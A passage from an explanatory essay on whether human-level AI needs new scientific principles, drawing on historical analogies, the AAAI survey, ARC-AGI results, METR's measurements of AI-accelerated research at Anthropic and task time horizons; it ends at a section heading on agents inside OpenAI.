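By about AD 300, alchemists in Egypt were trying to make gold from cheaper metals. The method that finally worked changed the nuclei of atoms and was not an improvement on theirs. Changing a nucleus usually takes millions of electronvolts, while a chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons and involves only a few per atom, so no furnace or acid could turn another metal into gold.

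Physicists who were not looking for gold found the science that the alchemists lacked. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 while studying the glow of uranium salts. In 1919 Rutherford reported that he had knocked hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen with fast particles from a radioactive source, and later work showed that the nitrogen had become oxygen. This was the first deliberate change of one element into another, and it came 23 years after the discovery of radioactivity. Alchemists had tried and failed for at least 1,600 years. An observer in 1890 could not have predicted the change from the record of alchemy, and would have had good reason to say it would never happen.

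This example supports a sceptic's claim that effort can't replace a missing principle, but not the further claim that the principle must take a long time to find.

### The trouble with cases chosen in hindsight

These six cases are famous, mostly because they succeeded, and were not chosen at random. Anyone who wants a particular answer can choose cases that support it. Even a fair sample of six would be too small to give a reliable average.

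Counting only finished projects also makes waits look shorter than they are. Suppose work on ten technologies begins in the same year, and five take 10 years while the other five take 100. A historian looking back after 50 years will find five completed projects with an average wait of 10 years, although the true average is 55. Fusion is in the table because it is a well-known unfinished project, but most unsuccessful projects leave few records.

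The time measured also depends on the starting date. Ammonia took four years from Haber's demonstration, 15 from Crookes's warning and 29 from Le Chatelier's rule of 1884. For AI, the wait so far is 70 years from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, or 14 years from 2012, when a neural network won a major contest in recognising photographs.

Historians can choose between such dates because they know which ideas turned out to matter, which forecasters don't yet know. If current methods lead to human-level AI, 2012 may look like the obvious start, but if they fail, the right starting date may still be in the future. The table therefore can't give a probability that AI will take 10 years or 100. It does show that both have precedents, which is a reason not to be confident in either.

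### What went with short waits

The ammonia and fission projects moved fastest once the decisive experiment had succeeded. Both teams had a number that measured their progress, the yield of ammonia for one and the value of k for the other. They could also run many small trials before building anything large. And they had a great deal of money, from a rich company for ammonia and a government at war for fission.

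Fusion researchers also have a clear number to aim for, the ratio of energy out to energy in, but their trials are very slow. 24 Kanal's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that workers at ITER needed three years to repair the edges of the chamber sections, which contributed to the delay. Funding has become more plentiful only recently, with private investment reaching a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Antena 3. If the cost of trials is the main obstacle, this money should help, because several companies can now test different designs at once.

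The alchemists had a measurable goal, since goldsmiths could tell real gold from imitations. Their trials were cheap, and some of them had royal patrons. They still failed, because their methods could not produce gold. A clear goal, cheap trials and money speed up a search only if the methods used can reach a solution. Mittasch's could, because his catalyst was among the materials he was able to test.

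AI companies have the money and can run cheap trials, at least with small models. Even their largest training runs are easier to repeat than the construction of a fusion reactor.

Progress towards human-level AI is harder to measure. In programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers, developers have something close to Mittasch's measure, the yield of ammonia. But for human-level AI as a whole, they have no equivalent of k, which Fermi's team used to judge how close they were to a self-sustaining reaction.

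AI is closer to ammonia than to fusion in its funding and the low cost of its experiments, which is a reason to expect fast progress on whatever current methods can achieve. Optimists can also point out that AI systems already do some of the work people do, whereas alchemists never made any gold, but this doesn't settle whether the same methods can do the rest. Perkin's chemistry, for example, gave him a good dye within months, but chemists still needed the theory of molecular structure before they could make quinine.

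## Does human-level AI still need scientific discoveries, or only more engineering?

Nobody knows yet whether human-level AI still needs scientific discoveries. Leaders of OpenAI believe they have the principles and mainly need to apply them on a larger scale. Several scientists who helped create today's methods believe something is missing. They disagree about what it is, and some expect to find it within a few years. In 2026 AI systems passed tests that one of these scientists designed to expose the missing abilities, so part of the dispute is now about what the tests measured.

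The answer also depends on what counts as a discovery. Until 2024 developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage of next-word prediction. They then began to use much more reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person grades the results, and training makes the successful ways of reasoning more likely. ARC Prize (2025), a nonprofit that sets reasoning tests for AI, ranks the resulting "reasoning systems" alongside the invention of language models. Either this was a discovery, made within two years of ChatGPT's release, or it was engineering, which can therefore produce very large jumps.

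### The case that the principles are known

In January 2025 Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but the full sentence, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, covers only AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that OpenAI has settled the debate about how far text models can go and that the technology "is going to go to AGI". Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, reports that Brockman considers himself "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. Brockman thinks it will still be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than others, but competent at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

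The main support for the view that only more engineering is needed is past progress. Loss has kept falling as the scaling laws predict, and reinforcement learning gave developers a second way to turn computing power into ability. Models struggled with long multiplication in 2020, and six years later their successors did research mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. An optimist can reasonably ask why the remaining weaknesses should be different from those already overcome.

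Brockman's percentage is much weaker evidence. It would be informative if the remaining work resembled the work already done. If the last 20 or 30% includes a science problem, the figure is no basis for estimating how long it will take. OpenAI also has an interest in persuading investors that its methods are enough.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and helped build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Text for pre-training is running out, and he doubts that scaling everything up 100-fold would transform what models can do.

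Sutskever's main reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new cases. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first. This would explain why a model can win programming contests but, when a user points out a bug, replace it with a second bug and then bring back the first.

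The Decoder (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever later clarified his position, saying that scaling will keep producing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. This makes his view harder to test, because rapid progress no longer counts against it. He also has a commercial interest in the view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on research. It had raised $3 billion by then, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

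François Chollet, who created the tests that ARC Prize runs, made a related argument in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of games may have very little intelligence. Chollet wants to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

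Marcus thinks the problem is how networks handle rules. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong, because that digit had always been 0 in training. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus thinks large models have a similar weakness, and that AI needs to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs.

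Other sceptics object to what the models learn from. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say, have no goal in the world, and do not learn from what happens after they act. LeCun similarly objects that they lack a world model, which would let a system predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best before acting. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on world models.

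Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, points out that humanity went from stone tools to space travel without anyone giving it new training data. He doubts that a group of language models left alone could do anything comparable. He expects the missing method to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, but he thinks superintelligence could follow very soon after someone finds it.

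Demis Hassabis and Andrej Karpathy are closer to the optimists. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants to push scaling as far as it will go and thinks AGI may also need one or two more breakthroughs. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed unsolved problems such as continual learning and computer use, and thought researchers could solve them all with enough work.

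These people propose conflicting remedies. Marcus wants developers to build more structure into AI, whereas Sutton argued in a famous essay that general methods with more computing power usually beat human-designed structure. Their disagreement makes it less likely that any one of them has found the missing principle, but it doesn't show that nothing is missing. They also disagree about whether a missing principle means a long wait.

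### The AAAI survey

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, to show that most researchers side with the sceptics. The society asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% of respondents said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The results appeared in a March 2025 report by 24 researchers.

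In total, 475 people took part in the AAAI (2025) survey. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America. The companies that build the largest models employ only a small share of AI researchers, so the survey mostly records the opinions of people outside them. These respondents are less likely to have a financial interest in optimism, but also less likely to have seen unpublished results.

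Respondents could also skip any topic. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of systems with physical bodies. If 31% also answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be based on about 147 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. But people chose whether to answer, so the true error could be larger, and no formula can estimate it.

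The survey question's wording matters more than the margin, because a respondent could call scaling alone insufficient and still expect the necessary additions within three years. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. Reasoning systems were only a few months old when the survey took place, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to count them as part of the current approach.

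Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. This is close to Marcus's view. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the report identified, including those in long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events.

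The survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was common among academic researchers in early 2025. It can't show whether they were right, and it predates most of the results now relevant to that question. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent, but its sample and questions differ too much from AAAI's to infer a trend.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure the ability that he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. The puzzles require basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, so training a system on large amounts of internet text should help it little.

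Scaling alone brought little progress on the puzzles for years. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and the much larger models of early 2024 solved about 5%. In December 2024, o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning systems, solved about 76%. Chollet was right that bigger pre-training runs would not be enough, but the method behind reasoning systems came from the same companies and used the same kind of network.

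ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models scored about 3% that May. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026. Smaller systems also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says the team's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

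The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small computer games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tried them on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. The score takes this number into account, so a system that wins by trying everything does poorly. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

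That setup is called a harness, which is the software that connects a model to the games. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can keep any notes it chooses to write, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. A second harness lets each model use memory features that its developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long histories. The harness makes a large difference:

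| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Only the scores in the standard column were obtained under the same conditions for every model. By late 2026 the best of these was 81.2%, up from about 0.5% nine months earlier.

#### Was the gap only engineering?

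The second column supports the optimists. Nobody retrained Astra between the two harnesses, so it must already have had most of the ability to play these games but lacked a good way to remember what it had worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score.

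OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI switched on two memory settings. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a common setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. This is a reasonable standard for comparing models, but it isn't a reason to think that a model without a memory feature lacks some scientific principle.

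Scores in the standard harness also rose greatly, so memory can't explain all of the gains. The models themselves must have improved, though part of that improvement could have come from training on similar games.

#### Or did the test miss the ability?

Developers build large collections of exercises for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want to do well. A model could then master one type of puzzle without becoming much better at learning in general. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) raised the same concern about the earlier tests, arguing that the reasoning of leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reason well mainly about the kinds of things their training covered.

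The first results on ARC-AGI-3 give this reading some support. Models that could already solve more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored almost nothing on the new games, while people managed both without special preparation. If the models had acquired a general ability to learn, more of their skill should have carried over to the games. But the harness may account for some of the failure, and test designers choose tasks that current models do badly on, so a low first score partly reflects that choice.

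The way Astra plays counts against the idea that it had simply memorised patterns. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could complete the games. In the standard harness, Astra wrote notes that described each game as a set of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded the order in which to move two mechanisms.

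In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting and predicting patrols, and finally one that checked its predictions against what happened. Someone who agrees with Marcus can point out that this is a neural network working with explicit symbols, as he recommended. An optimist can answer that the network wrote the symbols itself, so nobody had to build them in. If this is how neural networks and explicit symbols combine, combining them required less new science than Marcus expected.

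ARC Prize calls the results a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. A fourth test is planned for early 2027. If models again start near zero on tasks that untrained people find easy, their earlier successes probably owed a lot to specialised practice. A good first score would suggest that their ability to learn new things has become more general.

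### The supposed gaps, one by one

#### Continual learning

People learn throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so a year of work with a customer doesn't change them. Researchers could keep training the model on new experience, but this tends to damage abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Maintaining a separately trained copy for every user is also expensive.

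Developers work around this by giving models notes and searchable records. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that such workarounds can be very effective over the course of a game. One prize-winning method that Faisal describes keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code.

It is much less clear that notes would be enough for a job that takes years to learn. A trainee doctor can write down the dose of a drug, but couldn't learn to read a scan as well as an experienced radiologist from notes alone. For an AI model, learning skills like that probably requires changes to its parameters. One of the main open questions between the two sides is whether developers can make those changes safely and cheaply with known techniques. Several sceptics put continual learning high on their lists for this reason.

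#### Data efficiency

By age 15, a person may have heard about 150 million words. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Sutskever observes that the teenager knows far less than the model but seems to know it more deeply, and avoids mistakes the model makes.

LeCun argues that this comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte a second, then

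16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 10^14 bytes,

which is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. For LeCun, this is a reason to train AI on video and other sensory data. The calculation has a weakness, though, because children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason well.

Evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement. It can't have prepared them specifically for algebra or programming, yet many people learn these from a few textbooks. This is a good reason to suspect the brain uses a better learning method than today's networks. AI has narrowed the gap with people within a single task, as Astra's small number of actions shows, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material.

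A less efficient method can still reach the same level if there is enough data. Programming and mathematics have plenty, because computers can generate problems and check the answers. Human-level AI would also have to handle work where data is scarcer because examples are rare or feedback takes years, such as managing a company through a crisis.

#### Novelty

A system's ability to handle unfamiliar problems is only weak evidence that it can produce new ideas, and vice versa. The ARC tests measure the first ability, using problems whose solutions someone already knows. OpenAI's mathematical results are stronger evidence of the second, because nobody knew the proofs. But mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and proofs can be checked.

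Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test. Developers would train a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein had no formal statement to prove and had to decide which ideas about space and time to abandon. This might be difficult for present methods because reinforcement learning needs a way to grade attempts, and a new concept is hard to grade before anyone knows what it is good for. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is aiming its fourth test at what its organisers call the "invention gap".

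Very few people could pass Hassabis's test either. AI could do most jobs without this kind of originality, but the lack of it could delay superintelligence and would limit how much AI systems could help discover better AI methods.

#### Long-range planning

Long tasks are hard to learn because feedback comes late. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and that one grade applies to every step. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes only one attempt in a hundred, each attempt carries about 0.08 bits on average, however many hours of computing it took.

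Sutskever suggests adding a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to know that the last move was probably bad. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says anything they can do can be done without them, only more slowly. So on his account, planning is mainly a problem of efficiency, and poor generalisation is the more fundamental gap.

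The newest evidence shows steady gains on moderately long work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). These assignments have clear instructions and an end, whereas a research programme or a new business may last for years, and its goals can change along the way. Success on the assignments is therefore weak evidence about the planning that such long projects require.

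#### Reliability

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a system makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n.

A system with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. LeCun has used this calculation to argue that models which write one word after another are bound to go wrong in long answers. The calculation assumes that the models never notice their mistakes. If the same system caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Reasoning systems do check and revise their work, which is one reason they can now produce long proofs.

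AI models are still uneven. On a test that requires finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard for it, its success rate would be about 91% per attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. At the other extreme, Astra may always have answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failed the rest. The difference matters because developers can reduce occasional mistakes by having a system repeat its work and compare the results, whereas a question it always gets wrong requires an ability it doesn't have.

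Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software for five years, expects reliability to improve slowly. In his experience, getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and each further nine, such as 99.9%, takes as much again. He remembers a faultless ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, yet companies were still extending driverless taxi services from city to city more than ten years later. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, human-level AI could take many years even if it needs no new scientific discoveries.

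## Could AI systems supply the research ability that people lack?

If human-level AI still requires new discoveries, AI systems may make some of them. They already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, and they may soon do much more of the research. This is the most general reply to the claim that people aren't intelligent enough to build a superintelligence.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a superintelligence, which he called an ultraintelligent machine, could design better machines than people can and so begin recursive self-improvement. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

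Good's version of the argument still requires people to build something more capable than themselves. A weaker version only requires AI that can help with the next step. People who could never understand a superintelligence might still build a system that makes AI researchers 20% more productive. Those researchers could then build a better system sooner, and so on. Cognitive closure does not rule this out, because the people and machines that exist at each point only have to manage the next step. But the argument assumes that each step makes the next one easier to reach, which could fail if, for example, self-improvement only takes off above a tipping point like the one Walsh describes.

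### The sceptics' answer

AI may lack the abilities that research needs. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, recognise when a surprising result is only a bug in the code, and give up on a promising idea after months of work. These tasks require originality and long-range planning, two of the suspected gaps in current AI. If AI can't do them, people still must, and their pace limits the whole project. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would take half as long, and no further improvement in AI's half would shorten it. If AI instantly did 90% of the work, the project would take a tenth as long.

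In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued more broadly that a brain is only one part of what makes a person capable. People also depend on their bodies, their upbringing, and the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. No individual has designed an AI more intelligent than a person, and he saw no reason why a single, somewhat more intelligent machine should be able to do so alone. He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly steady, even though the resources devoted to it had grown exponentially. He gave several reasons, including one that resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake and another that researchers spend more and more of their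 time keeping up with one another.

The argument about lone brains applies less well to current AI, because language models learn from much of what civilisation has written and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The argument about science is harder to dismiss. An optimist can answer that discoveries have never directly produced more scientists, who take over twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a better AI model can be copied as soon as it exists. Whether that difference is enough to answer the argument depends on how fast research gets harder.

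### When would the loop speed up?

Economists use a simple equation to study this. Let A be the ability of AI systems and R the amount of research that goes into improving them. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × R^a,

where dA/dt is the speed at which ability rises and c is a constant. The exponent a describes the return on extra research at a given moment. If a is 1, twice as much research gives twice as much progress. If a is 0.7, it gives only about 1.6 times as much, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how much harder progress becomes as AI improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of growth:

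growth rate = c × A^(−b) × R^a.

If b is zero, the same amount of research always produces the same percentage gain. If b is above zero, research has to increase just to keep the growth rate constant.

In a complete loop, AI does the research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with kA, where k is another constant, gives

growth rate = c × k^a × A^(a−b).

The growth rate therefore rises with ability only if a exceeds b. If the two are equal, ability doubles at regular intervals. If a is smaller, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows examples in which b is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

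| a | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | About 30 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | Under 5 years |

Only the difference between a and b affects these results, so a = 0.7 with b = 0.4 gives the same answer as the bottom row. In that row the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within about five and a half years. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but ability could rise enormously before then. A small change in the exponents is therefore enough to turn the slow improvement that Walsh expects into Good's explosion.

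The best-known evidence on b comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published in 2020. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, while research productivity fell by about 7% a year. If a is 1, b is therefore roughly 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, and the corresponding value of b is about 3. A complete loop would speed up if b were 0.2 but slow down if it were 3.

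Neither value can be applied directly to AI. The model assumes that doubling A doubles the amount of research AI can do, and nobody knows how that relates to chip density or economic output. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, not just researchers. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, R depends on the square root of A, and the condition becomes a/2 > b. With b at 1, even a = 1.3 would no longer be enough.

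Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a newer model of this feedback in July 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, the model examines how AI may accelerate AI research and whether this effect could be strong enough to sustain itself. Any such model needs measurements of how much AI contributes to research, and AI companies hold the best data.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure the loop. Over 11 weeks at the company, the researchers examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

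The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes a passage stating that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that another range given in press reports, 1.3 to 3, is for METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

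The acceleration looks smaller across the industry. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its competitors. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

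#### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considered this number very uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be true, because a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without changing how fast its largest training runs grow.

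People still directed the work. Employees told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people and seldom through fully autonomous contributions. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view was that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This gives the sceptics' answer some support, although METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

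Anthropic grades its research work on its own scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no measured area had reached AL5.

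Estimates of how much individual researchers gain from AI vary widely. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Anthropic had separately reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that each line of code is as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

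#### Does a doubling mean the loop sustains itself?

We can't tell from a doubled pace whether a exceeds b. When AI first becomes useful to researchers, R increases and progress speeds up, even if a is small. If research stayed equally difficult, a doubling could mean that R grew 2.7-fold and a is 0.7, or that R grew 1.7-fold and a is 1.3. If R had grown 12-fold, a would be only about 0.28, so the highest answers in Anthropic's polls, taken literally, would suggest poor returns on extra research. The true value of a could be higher, because research may also have become harder during the year.

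Better evidence would come from several successive doublings of ability. If each took less time than the last, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, the loop would probably be sustaining itself. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds in this way. She did not work on METR's study, but from reading it she thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Progress can meet this threshold without accelerating further.

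METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop faster progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, it cautioned, which would make the later rate look better. But the estimate could be too low if AI automates more of the research.

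Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check this evidence themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other companies accelerate their AI R&D, which is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

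### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR is better known for its time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI can complete. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then give the tasks to an AI system and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In its simplest form the curve is

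chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k],

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. A task of length h gives a chance of exactly one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the system works for two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original study, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. For later models, it doubled about every four months. By early 2026 it had reached about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Estimates near that limit are imprecise because locating a system's horizon requires enough tasks that the system fails. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with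 a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% standard, arguing that reliability is the main problem with current AI and that a graph of tasks done correctly half the time does not address it. Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is what the formula gives when k is 1. With the same k, its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% reliability and 10 minutes at 99%. These last two figures are extrapolations, and METR has too little data at such high success rates to confirm them. But if k stays constant, every horizon doubles at the same rate, so a stricter standard delays a given level of ability without slowing the trend.

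The kind of task METR uses is a more serious problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists some differences from real work that METR acknowledged: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Work that passes an automatic test can also be unacceptable in practice. In March 2026 METR reported that the people in charge of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

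METR tried to address this in an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and concluded that these were also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse when tasks called for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

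Designing a test is close to what AI researchers do every week, so the first result is good evidence for the sceptics' answer. However, it shows what models could do in late 2026, not how quickly they were improving. Models also scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, and most of that gap closed within months. But ARC's games score players automatically, so they are much easier to use in training than METR's judgement of whether a proposed test is useful.

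### What agents do inside OpenAI

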